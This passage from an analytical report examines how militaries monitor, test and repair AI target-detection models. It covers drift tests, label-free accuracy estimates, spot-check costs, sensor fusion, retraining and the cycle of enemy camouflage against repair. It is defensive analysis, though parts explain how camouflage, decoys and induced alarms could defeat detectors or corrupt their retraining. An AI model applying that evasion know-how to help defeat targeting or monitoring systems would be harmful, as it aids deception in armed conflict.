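Under the Department of Defense manual, testing continues after a system enters service. Programme managers must set criteria that trigger new operational tests and have a plan for monitoring changes in the design or environment that may require them. The test strategy must also list the measures that testers will need to re-evaluate because of new sensors, new data or a rapidly changing threat. A new camera, a retrained model or a widespread change in enemy camouflage could therefore lead to another test.

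The manual doesn't specify what loss of recall, number of new images or length of time should automatically trigger a retest, so each programme has to choose its own thresholds. This flexibility makes sense, because a small loss of recall may matter more for a weapon than for a surveillance tool. But it also lets a programme choose thresholds so loose that they rarely trigger a retest.

After an update, testers have to check for losses as well as gains. Suppose the old model finds 900 of 1,000 test vehicles and the new one finds 920. The new model may have gained 60 vehicles and lost 40 that the old one found. If all 40 were in snow, the update would be a poor choice for a unit about to fight in winter, despite the higher total. The manual suggests differential testing, which compares the outputs of similar systems and treats disagreements as signs of a fault. In this example, testers would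 examine the 100 vehicles on which the models disagree instead of all 1,000.

Even this smaller test may be shortened or skipped to save time. According to War on the Rocks, a board created under the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy can waive testing requirements that don't come from statute. The manual is a departmental rule, so the board could presumably waive parts of it. A commander whose thoroughly tested model has stopped finding trucks may reasonably prefer a barely tested update. But a quick comparison on the old test set would at least show whether the update misses anything the previous version could find.

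## Can degradation be noticed in the field without correct labels?

A rule that requires a new test when recall falls is useful only if somebody notices the fall. Software can often detect that a camera's images have changed, and the best methods can roughly estimate how much accuracy a detector has lost. But every estimate depends on an assumption about what has changed, and an enemy who disguises a few vehicles can leave the overall statistics almost unchanged. Human reviewers can find some disguised vehicles, but if one frame in 1,000 contains a target, they would have to check about 30,000 frames to notice a fall in recall from 90% to 70%.

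Reviewers can catch false positives, but a missed truck produces no box or alert. If it drives away, the army may never learn it was there. Zhang and colleagues warn that attacks causing misses therefore put the defender at a disadvantage. They write that the time needed to notice one "depends on luck and spot check frequency", or on statistical alerts.

Some correct labels arrive later, from strike footage, patrols or captured vehicles. Most are for vehicles that somebody had already found, so recall calculated from them will probably be too high.

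### Comparing recent images with training images

A drift test compares recent images with the training images and ignores the model's answers. Software first reduces each image to a short list of numbers, often the values in one of the detector's inner layers. The *maximum mean discrepancy*, or MMD, then measures how far apart the two sets are. A function k gives any two images a similarity between 0 and 1, and:

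MMD² = average k(training, training) + average k(recent, recent) − 2 × average k(training, recent)

If both sets come from the same conditions, images resemble the other set about as much as their own, and MMD² is close to 0. Suppose that after the first snow the average similarity is 0.8 within each set but 0.5 between them. MMD² is then 0.8 + 0.8 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.6. To check whether chance could produce a value this high, the software shuffles the images between the two sets many times and recalculates MMD² each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles reach 0.6, it raises an alarm.

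This test should work well for snow or a dirty lens, which affect nearly every frame. With enough images, however, it will also react to harmless changes, such as a freshly ploughed field, so an alarm doesn't prove that the detector has become less accurate. Even if nothing changes, a daily test at the 5% level will raise about 18 false alarms a year. Video will raise that number if the software treats 1,000 nearly identical frames from one flight as 1,000 independent images.

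### Scoring single images as unfamiliar

An out-of-distribution score applies the same idea to one image at a time. Ferreira and colleagues describe several kinds. One uses a second network that has learned to compress training images and rebuild them. If it rebuilds a new image badly, the image is probably unlike those in the training set. Another kind measures how far the detector's inner values for a new image lie from their training average. For a single value:

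distance = |new value − training average| / standard deviation

If the training average is 4, the standard deviation is 0.5 and a new image gives 6, the distance is 4 standard deviations, which would be very unusual. For many values, the Mahalanobis distance also accounts for values that tend to rise and fall together.

A detector may easily find a truck on red soil, even if it has never seen such a scene, yet miss a truck in an ordinary frame. Ferreira and colleagues therefore want researchers to judge these monitors by the wrong predictions they catch, rather than the unfamiliar images they flag. Monitors based on the model's confidence show promise at picking out unfamiliar images but seem to do worse at picking out errors. In an earlier comparison, Ferreira's team found unsatisfactory results for several methods that had looked good in their original papers.

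False alarms are also a problem. Researchers often set a monitor's threshold so that it accepts 95% of valid images. Video at 30 frames per second has 108,000 frames an hour, so such a monitor could wrongly flag about 5,400 of them. Operators would do better to watch the average score over several minutes, although an average can hide a single unfamiliar truck.

### Estimating accuracy from the model's own scores

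The simplest way to estimate accuracy without labels is to average the detector's confidence in its chosen classes. If the average is 92%, the estimated error rate is 8%. This works only if the scores match the true probabilities, and they often stop doing so after a shift.

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) introduces a more careful version, average thresholded confidence. It uses labelled images from the original conditions to set a threshold. If the model gets 8% of those images wrong, the software finds the confidence score that 8% of them fall below, say 0.7. If 20% of new images then score below 0.7, the estimated error rate is 20%. On a range of standard image and text datasets, these estimates were two to four times as accurate as those from earlier methods.

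Radar data from the sea gave a much worse result. In *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments*, Zang, Lin and colleagues (2026) used recordings from a coastal radar at Yantai, China. The radar had observed buoys and passing cargo ships for about a minute every hour over nearly three days, as the sea grew rougher and calmer. They added the echoes of one simulated target, then trained eight detectors, each on a single recording, and tested each on the other 70.

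When the detectors only had to tell targets from sea clutter, error-rate estimates based on average confidence were off by a mean of 32 percentage points, and those based on thresholded confidence by 27. These means give badly failing detectors as much weight as slightly degraded ones, so they may be higher than a plain average over all recordings would be. But an army most needs to notice the badly failing detectors, and these often still gave wrong answers with high confidence.

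Zang and colleagues propose comparing the detector's scores with the proportion of targets in the training data. Suppose that half of the training examples were targets, and that in ten new examples the detector gives two a 90% chance of being a target and eight a 10% chance (invented numbers). Average confidence puts the error rate at 10%. The new method assumes that five of the ten must be targets, so it assigns that label to the five highest scores and measures the average gap between scores and labels:

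estimated error = (2 × 0.1 + 3 × 0.9 + 5 × 0.1) / 10 = 34%

If there are five targets and the detector has missed three, the true error rate is 30%, so the estimate is close. On the radar data, the method's estimates were off by 3.8 points on average, or 2.2 in a version that adds a threshold. These errors rose to 9.5 and 6.2 points when the detectors had to distinguish five classes.

The method depends on the proportion of targets staying the same. If three of the five targets have sailed away, the detector in the example has made no errors, but the estimate is still 34%. Enemy vehicles come and go much more often than a moored buoy, so these good results may not carry over to a battlefield.

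### Estimates for object detectors

The radar detectors only had to classify one small patch of sea at a time. A detector that draws boxes can also put them in the wrong place, so *Automated Model Evaluation for Object Detection via Prediction Consistency and Reliability* (Yoo, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) instead estimates mean average precision (mAP), which reflects errors in both classification and placement. A detector first produces many overlapping boxes around an object, then normally keeps only the one with the highest score. The method uses the discarded boxes to estimate mAP.

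For a confident final box, Yoo and colleagues check how many of the overlapping boxes also scored highly. A high number usually goes with a correct detection. For an unconfident final box, they check how closely the discarded boxes match it. A close match is a bad sign because the detector has repeatedly picked out the same spot without ever becoming confident, and often there is nothing there.

To turn these two measures into an estimate, they altered labelled photographs by adding effects such as fog, snow, blur and noise, and fitted a formula:

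estimated mAP = w₀ + w₁ × consistency + w₂ × reliability

They fitted the weights on nine collections of vehicle photographs and tested the formula on a tenth, repeating this for each collection. Across four detectors, the typical error was 4.6 points of mAP, compared with 9.3 for average confidence. Because each test used unaltered photographs from a new collection, the result is good evidence about a new place or camera but weaker evidence about real snow. In their artificially degraded sets, true mAP ranged from nearly 0 to 40%. With an error of 4.6 points, the formula can show that a detector has lost half its mAP, but not that it has lost two or three points.

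*Cumulative Consensus Score* (Manoharan, Yin and colleagues, 2025) addresses a narrower question that matters after an update: which of two detectors works better on current images. The software makes nine copies of each image, with small changes in brightness, blur or noise, and measures how much each detector's boxes move between copies. It rates the detector whose boxes move less as the better one.

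On 1,000 driving photographs, this method agreed with the labels 95% of the time for one pair of detectors, counting only the 130 photographs on which both measures showed a clear preference. For another pair, a barely trained detector and a fully trained one of the same design, it agreed 73% of the time. Average confidence agreed with the labels 55% of the time, little better than chance.

Steady boxes are also a poor guide to missed targets, as the team's own simplified model shows. If a detector finds a target in each copy with probability p, the chance that two copies give the same result is:

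agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

The chance that both copies give the same result is 0.82 when the detection probability p is 0.9, and also 0.82 when p is 0.1, so a detector that nearly always misses is as consistent as one that nearly always succeeds. Manoharan and colleagues give a score of zero when neither copy has a box. This avoids rewarding the bad detector, but it gives a frame with a missed truck the same score as a frame of an empty field.

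*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) also warns that agreement can rise while predictions are consistently wrong. It proposes using a broadly trained model alongside the specialised one, which generally gives better performance estimates. The broadly trained model might help with snow or unusual terrain, but its training data may include no more examples of netted launchers than the military model's.

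### Fewer targets or fewer detections?

An army can also use a detector's reports to estimate how many targets remain. With q for the share of candidates that the detector reports:

share of targets = (q − false-alarm rate) / (recall − false-alarm rate)

With a recall of 0.9 and a false-alarm rate of 0.01, the detector reports 9.9% of candidates as targets when 10% are targets. If it later reports 5.45%, the formula gives a target share of 5%, so half the targets appear to have left. But the detector would report almost the same share, 5.4%, if all the targets were still there and its recall had fallen to 0.45.

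Garg and colleagues prove that no method can determine a model's accuracy on unlabelled data unless the assumptions about the shift leave only one possible P(y|x), the chance that a given image shows a target. Without such assumptions, no number of old labelled images and new unlabelled ones is enough.

A small invented example shows how much room this leaves. A detector reports every sharp image as a target and every blurred one as a non-target. In a labelled test of 100 targets and 100 non-targets, 90 of the targets and 30 of the non-targets are sharp, so recall is 90% and accuracy is 80%. In the field, 72 of the next 200 images are sharp. That count fits at least three explanations:

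| What stayed the same | Real targets | Targets found | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The chance that a sharp or blurred image shows a target (covariate shift) | 70 | 54 | 77% | 83% |
| The appearance of targets and non-targets (label shift) | 20 | 18 | 90% | 72% |
| The number of targets and the appearance of non-targets | 100 | 42 | 42% | 56% |

All three rows use the same detector and images. Confidence-based estimates rely on the assumption in the first row, the formula for counting targets relies on the one in the second, and Zang and colleagues' method assumes a fixed share of targets, as in the third. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that research on such estimates has mostly relied on strong assumptions about the source of the change.

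An army may have other evidence for choosing a row, but the estimate is then only as reliable as that evidence. For example, a report that an armoured brigade has left supports the second row, and photographs of newly covered trucks support the third.

### A change to one frame in a thousand

Snow changes nearly every frame, but new covers on an enemy's trucks change only the frames with trucks in them. If a share a of the images changes and the rest stay as they were:

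MMD² = a² × (MMD² if every image had changed)

With one target in 1,000 frames, a² is one millionth, and the 0.6 from the snow example shrinks to 0.0000006. Random variation in MMD² between two samples of n images is roughly 1/n, so the test would need more than a million independent frames to detect the covers. The weather would probably change far more than the trucks while those frames were being collected.

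Accuracy also changes little when a model starts missing rare targets. If one candidate in 1,000 is a target and recall falls from 90% to zero, accuracy falls by only 0.09 percentage points. The best method for estimating accuracy on the sea-radar data had an average error 24 times that large. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) partly addresses this by correcting the model's confidence separately for each class, so that the common class doesn't dominate the rare one. This allows estimates of measures other than accuracy, but the correction for trucks, for example, can still be wrong when the trucks' appearance changes.

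Testing a more selective set of images helps. If the software examines only small areas along roads, and one in ten contains a vehicle, a² is 10,000 times larger than before. But the army then has to know where to look, and an enemy can respond by leaving the roads.

An enemy can also choose a disguise that looks ordinary. A drift test or an out-of-distribution score would not detect a van full of soldiers, for example. Bold stripes are much easier to flag as unfamiliar, which is another reason to doubt that they would work for long.

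### What human spot checks cost

People can find missed targets by looking through frames that the model reported as empty as well as those with detections. The cost depends on how many real targets they need to find. To notice a fall in recall from 0.9 to 0.7, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 90% chance of noticing a real fall, the usual approximation is:

targets needed = [(1.645 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 1.282 × √(0.7 × 0.3)) / (0.9 − 0.7)]² ≈ 29

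The value 1.645 corresponds to the 5% and 1.282 to the 90%. About 30 targets are therefore enough, but if one frame in 1,000 contains a target, reviewers have to look at about 30,000 frames to find that many. At five seconds a frame, that takes about 42 hours.

Because misses come in whole numbers, the reviewers can't match both percentages exactly. If they raise an alarm at six or more misses out of 30, the false-alarm rate is about 7% and they notice the fall 92% of the time. Raising the threshold to seven lowers the false-alarm rate to 3% and the chance of noticing the fall to 84%.

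Smaller losses take far more data and time to notice. Detecting a fall from 0.9 to 0.85 requires about 360 targets, or 360,000 frames and 500 hours. Each target must also come from a separate encounter, as in a field trial.

Two analysts who each spend an hour a day on this would need three weeks to get through 30,000 frames. Zhang and colleagues expect the software side of a repair to be quicker, taking days to weeks to develop a countermeasure and hours to distribute an update, so noticing the problem could easily be the slowest part.

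Reviewers can save time by choosing frames where targets are more likely, such as road junctions or places where a radio has been transmitting. If one frame in 50 holds a target, they need to review only 1,500 frames. The resulting estimate of recall applies to those places and may be too low or too high for the rest of the front. Checking candidates that scored just below the reporting threshold takes even less time. It would catch the shadowed truck that scored 0.41, but not a truck that the detector never made a candidate.

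An army also knows where its own vehicles are, so a drone that regularly flies over them can collect labelled examples with almost no extra effort. If recall on friendly trucks suddenly falls, the likely cause is the weather, the camera or a faulty update. This check can't reveal the effect of a new covering on enemy vehicles, because the friendly trucks don't have it.

Spot checks also assume that the reviewers can see what the model missed. If a camouflage net hides a truck from both the model and the reviewers, the reviewers record an empty frame, and the estimated recall comes out too high. Thermal or radar images of the same place may help the reviewers, unless the net also hides the truck from those sensors.

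### What several sensors can and can't add

Sensor fusion combines the outputs of several sensors into one judgement. The simplest version is a vote. Suppose that three sensors each have a recall of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, that their errors are independent, and that one candidate in 1,000 is a target:

| Rule for reporting a target | Recall | False-alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
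| One sensor alone | 90% | 1% | 8% |
| At least two of three | 97% | 0.03% | 77% |
| Any one of three | 99.9% | 3% | 3% |

The majority vote looks excellent only because errors are assumed to be independent. If a cover reduces the recall of the daylight and thermal cameras to 10% but leaves radar at 90%, the majority rule finds only 17% of the covered targets. The army would do far better to rely on the radar alone, which would find 90%.

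Zhang and colleagues use a fatal accident to show that a majority vote among sensors can be wrong. On 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a woman walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had a camera, a radar and a lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Two of the three failed to detect her correctly, so a majority vote would have given the wrong result. The camera did not detect her until two seconds before the impact.

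Zhang and colleagues infer from the crash investigators' report that Uber's software relied on individual sensors' detections as they came in, rather than taking a vote among the sensors. In the last 5.6 seconds before the collision, the software changed its classification of the woman at least six times. Each time, it treated her as a new object and discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't detect that she was crossing the car's path. It also treated anything classed as "other" as stationary. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changes, and according to the investigators' report, this version would have prevented the collision.

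A military system can avoid the same mistake by keeping a list of objects and matching each new detection to it by position and movement, whatever class the detector has chosen. If radar finds an object moving along a road at 40 kilometres per hour and a camera labels it "building" a few seconds later, the system can match the two detections and flag the label for checking, because buildings don't move. Tracking also keeps evidence from earlier in a flight, when the angle or light may have been better. It can't help with a vehicle that no sensor has detected.

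The case is a single civilian accident in which nobody was trying to deceive the car. An enemy may find it harder to fool several sensors than one. Zhang and colleagues expect multiple sensors to defeat most computed attacks, because a printed patch has no effect on radar. A net that also blocks heat and radar would be a more serious threat to a combined system.

### Disagreement as a warning

Disagreement between sensors is useful even if nobody knows which one is right. Ferreira and colleagues describe a monitor that runs a detector on pictures from two cameras side by side. If the detector finds an object in one picture but not in the nearly identical other one, it has probably missed something. Another monitor checks for flicker, because a real vehicle shouldn't keep appearing and disappearing from one frame to the next. More flicker than usual suggests that the detector's scores for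 vehicles are close to the detection threshold.

Analysts can estimate a detector's recall by comparing its results with those of a different sensor. Suppose that radar finds 50 vehicles, analysts confirm that they are real, and the camera's detector found 45 of them, for an estimated recall of 90%. If the detector finds only 35 of 50 the next month, its recall has probably fallen to about 70%. This is one of the least laborious checks because analysts need to confirm only 50 vehicles instead of reviewing 30,000 frames.

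Shared errors again make the estimate unreliable. If nets hide 40 of 100 trucks from both camera and radar, and each sensor finds 90% of the other 60, the camera finds 54. Its true recall is 54%, but it still finds about 90% of the trucks that radar finds. The estimate can therefore reveal a covering that works against one sensor, but gives no sign of one that works against both.

Sensors also give conflicting results for ordinary reasons, such as when a parked truck looks as warm as its background to a thermal camera (thermal crossover), and sometimes because the object is a decoy. The useful signal is a rise in conflicting results above the normal rate for that hour, place and season. An army has to record that rate before it can notice a change.

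### What to do when an alarm sounds

Ferreira and colleagues found that most research on monitors covers how to raise an alarm but not how to respond to one. Operators in the field have to respond, usually without knowing the cause. They can start with the explanations that are easiest to check by inspecting the lens, running the model on a friendly vehicle in a known position, and comparing the model's reports with another sensor's. If all of that looks normal, the next step is for a person to quickly review the places where targets are most likely to be.

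Until they have an answer, they should stop treating a lack of detections as evidence that an area is empty. A commander who has been sending supply trucks down a road because the system reports no enemy vehicles nearby needs to hear about the alarm straight away.

Some faults have an immediate remedy, such as haze-reducing software or a backup camera. A higher-resolution sensor can re-image a doubtful spot. Ferreira and colleagues also suggest using a broader label, such as "vehicle" for an object that might be a car or a truck. The broader label is enough to direct an analyst's attention but not to justify a strike.

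Civilian systems usually hand control to a person as a last resort, but Ferreira and colleagues warn that this can be dangerous when the person has to react quickly. For an attack drone it may also be impossible, because jamming may have cut the radio link. Such a drone needs an instruction before launch, for example to break off the attack if its monitor raises an alarm. An enemy who discovers that rule could try to trigger the alarm with strange patterns. The army would then have to choose between losing attacks and ignoring the alarm to trust a detector that may be wrong.

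Finally, the unit should save the flagged frames for labelling and retraining. It should also save a random sample of the other frames, because the monitors are likely to miss a well-disguised truck.

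## How are models repaired, and how fast does the enemy adapt?

Engineers repair a model by using saved frames to produce a new version. The US Navy and its contractors say they have cut the time this takes for underwater mine detection from six months to about a week. A Ukrainian acoustic network reportedly collects the data for a new type of drone in about a week. Neither figure includes the time needed to notice that a model is failing, and an enemy crew can repaint a truck in much less than a week.

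Some failures can be fixed without retraining the model. Cleaning fixes a dirty lens, and if targets have only become rarer (label shift), engineers can correct the scores and move the threshold. For snow and other covariate shifts, they mainly need to train the model on images of the new conditions. Concept shift takes more work because people also have to correct the old labels. For example, if the enemy has begun to move troops in vans, adding new images without relabelling the old ones gives the model contradictory examples.

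### Finding and labelling new examples

Humphreys told RFE/RL that a classifier would need thousands of images of dazzle-painted vehicles. These are hard to collect because the model misses those vehicles, so the first few images have to come from reviewers, another sensor or strike footage. Software can then compare the detector's internal values for those vehicles with its values for stored frames, and show a person the closest matches. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings commercial technology into the military, says on its page *Arize Ai* that a tool the company Arize AI built for the Navy groups data to help developers identify new targets faster.

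The time this takes depends on how many vehicles carry the disguise. Suppose drones film 200 different trucks a day and the repair needs footage of 300 different striped ones. If 1% of trucks have stripes, collecting that footage takes 150 days, but if all of them do, it takes a day and a half. An enemy that repaints its whole fleet gets the most protection at first but also supplies the examples for the repair fastest.

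Labelling is quicker. At 20 seconds a box, 3,000 boxes take about 17 hours, so five people could finish in an afternoon. Keeping the labels consistent is harder. According to CSIS, the Avengers team, which develops detection models for Ukraine's defence ministry, relied on volunteers and private companies for labelling and wrote them standards covering resolution, season and other details. Engineers can use these details to select, for example, only winter footage from one type of drone.

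The collection now holds 5 million labelled frames and is still growing, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*. The ministry says a detector trained on these frames finds 70% of all enemy targets in real time. It doesn't explain how it counted targets that nobody found, so the true recall could be lower. The ministry's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom* describes a separate service that holds daylight and thermal images of aerial targets in varied weather. More than 100 companies have access to it. The UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle-winning technology* announces a deal that gives Britain access to the Avengers data.

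Even a large set of training data can become less useful when the fighting changes. The first Avengers models were trained on footage from fixed cameras along major roads. After Russian forces retreated from northern Ukraine, their vehicles no longer moved freely in most areas, so the footage and the models lost much of their use. The team switched to drone footage, which showed vehicles at different sizes and angles. CSIS doesn't say how long the switch took, but it was a much bigger job than adding a new paint scheme to the training data.

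### What retraining costs on older conditions

Engineers usually start from the existing weights and continue training. If they use only striped trucks, the formula that measures errors no longer counts mistakes on plain ones. The adjustments that help with stripes can then overwrite what the model had learned about everything else, which researchers call *catastrophic forgetting*. The usual remedy is to mix old examples with new ones:

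total error = (1 − m) × error on old examples + m × error on new examples

A larger m makes the model learn the new disguise faster and forget more. The recall figures below are invented.

| Model | Plain trucks | Striped trucks |
|---|---|---|
| Before the repair | 90% | 30% |
| Retrained on striped trucks only | 70% | 90% |
| Retrained on a mixture | 88% | 85% |

The second model finds more trucks than the first only if more than a quarter of the enemy's trucks have stripes. The third is better than the first once about 4% of the trucks have them. The right update therefore depends on how common the disguise is, which the army may not know.

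In a RAND simulation, Zhang and colleagues retrained a model to counter radar reflectors, which brought its mAP back to 56%. They give no score for the retrained model on vehicles without reflectors, so we don't know whether retraining made it less accurate on those vehicles.

Ukrainian developers reduce the problem by training several small models instead of one large one. According to CSIS, small specialised models have proved much more accurate on drone footage, and developers can retrain them quickly. A team can replace its winter model without changing the summer one. However, somebody has to choose the right model for each flight. If the team instead ran all the models and accepted any detection, it would get the false alarms from every model.

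Checking an update for such losses is called regression testing. The Avengers team keeps a separate validation set for comparing models. For a particular Russian tank, the set includes images of it in other colours, under camouflage, in bushes and behind an anti-drone net. Once somebody has found striped trucks, images of them can be added to such a set, so that a later update that makes the model miss them will fail the test.

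Testing the repaired model uses up scarce examples. If the team has 300 examples of striped trucks and sets aside 60 for testing, a measured recall of 85% has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points.

### Getting the update to the devices

Before distributing the model, engineers have to convert it to run on each type of onboard computer, which the Defense Innovation Unit lists as a requirement. Radio barely penetrates seawater, so the Navy sends new models to its underwater drones when they surface. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that the Navy used to take the drones out of the water to update them.

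A weak connection may be enough to send an updated model, since 20 megabytes takes about 27 minutes at 100 kilobits per second. Drones packed in crates have no connection, so somebody has to update them by hand or accept that they will fly with the old model. Ukraine reportedly used 10,000 Hornets in three months, or about 110 a day. At that rate, units would need about 27 days to use up a hypothetical stock of 3,000 drones with the old model.

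A fix to one model also doesn't reach every drone. Ukrainian units use more than 70 AI systems to strike targets, and more than 200 companies make AI-enabled drones, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Smart weapons*. Each developer may have to retrain its own model. This variety slows repairs but also makes one paint scheme less likely to defeat every system.

### How long do repairs take?

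Zhang and colleagues give rough timescales for each stage of a response. They are estimates rather than measurements.

| Stage | Estimated time |
|---|---|
| Noticing the attack | Highly variable |
| Developing a software patch, countermeasure or new tactic | Days to weeks |
| Distributing software | Hours |
| Training personnel | Weeks |

Retraining people takes much longer than sending out the software. If the response includes a new procedure, such as checking certain roads by eye, the model may be ready well before its users have learned the procedure.

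The estimates accompany the analogy with radio and radar in the Second World War, when it also mattered how fast each side withdrew defeated devices. Replacing software should be much faster than replacing wartime hardware. Noticing a failure may be harder now, because the operator of a jammed radar can often see that something is wrong, but when a model misses a truck, the frame just looks empty.

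The best-documented update times come from Project AMMO, which the Navy and the Defense Innovation Unit began in 2022 to keep mine-detection models up to date. Underwater drones scan the seabed with sonar, and the models distinguish mines from objects such as fish traps. The models can need retraining when the drones move from a sandy seabed to one with rock or debris. Officials told Bloomberg that the time to deploy a model had fallen from six months to less than a week. Sailors still review the images, but missions need ten fewer sailors and take two fewer days.

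At an exercise in autumn 2023, the Navy collected sensor data, trained new models against a wider range of threats and returned them to operators. The tools cut the update time by 97%, according to the trade site ExecutiveBiz, which relays the Defense Innovation Unit's announcement. *What the Navy AI and Data Strategy Asks of Defense Programs*, by Domino Data Lab, one of the contractors, reports that deployment time fell from six months to six days, also a 97% cut, and that retraining time, counted separately, fell from 12 months to six days.

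These figures agree, but they all come from the project's sponsors or suppliers. None of the accounts includes the number of mines the models found before and after an update, so they don't show whether a model delivered in six days works well.

In April 2026 the Navy awarded Domino a contract worth up to $99.7 million to expand the project during the effort to clear Iranian mines from the Strait of Hormuz. *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino for options* (Stone, 2026) quotes the company's chief operating officer as saying that drones trained on Russian mines in the Baltic could be ready for Iranian ones "in a week rather than a year". He was describing a hypothetical move, and the Navy had no immediate comment. Retraining in a week would presumably also require having images of Iranian mines.

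Zvook, Ukraine's acoustic network, listens for drones and missiles over about 20,000 square kilometres. When a new type appears, the team needs about a week to collect enough recordings, then updates all the stations remotely, according to CSIS. That week doesn't include training or testing. Zvook has an easier task than a camera looking for trucks, because a drone makes noise over many stations on its way to a target, and the sound of its engine is hard to disguise quickly.

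### New paint, retraining and newer paint

Humphreys expects the striped trucks to start a cycle in which engineers retrain the classifier on the paint, the Russians change the paint, and the engineers retrain it again. A spokesman for Brave1 told RFE/RL that Russian forces were "continuously testing new camouflage, and we are continuously adapting too", but he gave no specifics.

RFE/RL suggests that the patterns may already be evolving, because a truck with swirling paint appeared after the first zebra stripes. This is weak evidence of a cycle of repair and adaptation. Two units may have painted their trucks differently, and nobody has shown that engineers retrained a model between the two sightings.

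A simple model shows why speed matters. Suppose that the enemy changes its appearance every T days, each change defeats the current model, and a repair takes R days from the first use of the new appearance. Then:

share of time degraded = R / T, up to a maximum of 1

| Repair time R | Enemy changes every T days | Share of time degraded |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 60 days | 23% |
| 14 days | 10 days | 100% |
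| 7 days | 60 days | 12% |
| 7 days | 10 days | 70% |

In the second row, each repair arrives after the enemy has moved on to another pattern. Cutting R from 14 days to 11 would not help there, because the repair would still be too late. Real values of T are hard to find. CEPA's *Ukraine's World-Beating Combat Library Opens for Business* reports that the innovation cycle at the front takes months or sometimes weeks, but that estimate covers military technology in general rather than camouflage.

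R also has to include the time it takes to notice the problem. If the update takes six days, as in Project AMMO, and the spot checks take three weeks, as in the earlier example with two analysts, R is 27 days, and the model is degraded 45% of the time when T is 60 days. Halving the update time reduces this only to 40%, while halving the detection time reduces it to 28%. An army that already updates its models within a week should probably spend its next money on detecting failures faster.

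The model leaves out the size of the loss. A covering that cuts recall from 90% to 80% does far less harm than one that cuts it to 10%, but both count as degradation. The model also assumes the enemy repaints every vehicle on the same day. Repainting a real fleet takes weeks, so some trucks remain easy to find while engineers collect images of the others.

Successive repairs may also make new camouflage patterns less and less effective. A detector trained on zebra stripes and swirls, for example, might handle a third high-contrast pattern without further training. But if each repair makes the detector worse at handling earlier patterns, the enemy can reuse its old paint.

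The least realistic assumption is that the enemy follows a timetable. Paint that still works gives a crew no reason to replace it. Suppose instead that the enemy repaints only after losses rise, and needs S days after each repair to notice and react. The whole cycle then lasts R + S days:

share of time degraded = R / (R + S)

With R at 14 days and S at 10, the share is 58%. It never reaches 100%, because the repaired model always works for S days. To avoid those S days, the enemy would have to repaint just before each repair arrives, without knowing when that will be. Repairs are also hard to detect afterward, because the enemy can't tell from a destroyed truck whether software or a person found it.

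Cost also limits how often the enemy changes its attack. Zhang and colleagues argue that a computed attack works only once if the defender discovers it, because engineers can easily train a model against a specific example. They think an enemy is unlikely to keep repainting a patch the size of a football field if the defender can detect each version within days. Their argument is much weaker for a truck, which takes only a few tins of paint to repaint.

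### Models that adapt while in use

A model that adjusted itself during a flight would shorten R to minutes or seconds. One method changes only how the network scales its inner values. Many networks subtract the training average from each value and divide by the standard deviation. Suppose that the average is 4, the standard deviation is 0.5, and the edge of a truck produces a value of 5:

(5 − 4) / 0.5 = 2

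If snow adds 2 to every value, the same edge produces 7, which the old scaling turns into 6. Later layers may never have received such a number from a truck. If the software updates the average to 6, the result is 2 again, and it has needed no labels. It can do this gradually with each frame:

new average = (1 − α) × old average + α × average of the current frame

With α at 0.01 and 30 frames per second, the software makes about 63% of the adjustment in 3.3 seconds. A drone that circles a burning depot would therefore adapt to smoke within seconds and start its next search with the wrong settings. An enemy could light fires to cause this. A smaller α makes the software harder to mislead but slower to adapt to real snow. With either setting, the method does little about striped trucks, because one truck in 1,000 frames hardly changes the average.

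Another method, *self-training*, treats the model's own answers as labels and adjusts the weights to agree with them. This can reinforce mistakes. If a shadowed truck scores 0.41, the system counts it as background, and the next adjustment may lower its score to 0.35. A decoy that scores 0.8 counts as a launcher, and its score rises. An enemy could exploit this by displaying decoys long enough for the model to train on them.

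Engineers can limit such damage by capping how far the settings may move and resetting them after each flight. They can also run an unchanged copy of the model alongside the adapting one and compare the two on friendly vehicles. Testing remains difficult because 1,000 drones that adapt separately end up with 1,000 slightly different models, none tested in its current form.

CSIS says that drones could learn from each operation, but it describes current use in Ukraine as basic recognition and tracking. In *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, the Institute for the Study of War says that people still have to modify and train the models for new environments. Neither source describes a drone in service that safely retrains itself.

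### Decoys and missed trucks in the training data

Frames from the field can also be mislabelled when they are used in ordinary retraining. RAND points out that decoys give the defender examples to train on, but this helps only if somebody recognises them as decoys. In the earlier example with 20 launchers and 80 decoys, the 30 strikes hit about 8 launchers and 22 decoys. If analysts label every target in the strike footage "launcher", nearly three quarters of the new launcher examples will show decoys.

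Training on those images would teach the detector to accept decoys more readily. If acceptance rose from 60% to 90%, the next 30 strikes against the original numbers of launchers and decoys would hit 6 launchers instead of 8. The error might not show up in testing. If the test images came from the same footage, each decoy reported as a launcher would count as correct, and the score would improve. A decoy that soldiers keep repairing is especially harmful because every strike on it can add another false example.

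Missed targets contaminate the data in the opposite way. The Avengers team developed models to help analysts with labelling, which saves time. But if analysts only check the boxes that a model proposes, any truck it misses stays unlabelled. Training then treats that truck as background and penalises the next model for finding it. Collecting more data doesn't solve this, because the same model would keep missing the same kind of truck.

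To reduce both errors, a team can wait for evidence of what a strike hit before labeling the target, keep uncertain images out of training, and have people search a sample of frames without seeing the model's boxes. These precautions add days to R. If an update looks suspicious, engineers can use a record of where each label came from to remove a bad batch without discarding everything collected that month.

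### What to use until the repair is ready

The quickest fallback is to return to the previous version of the model. This helps if an update caused the failure, or if the enemy has gone back to an appearance that only the older model recognises, but not against a covering that neither version has seen.

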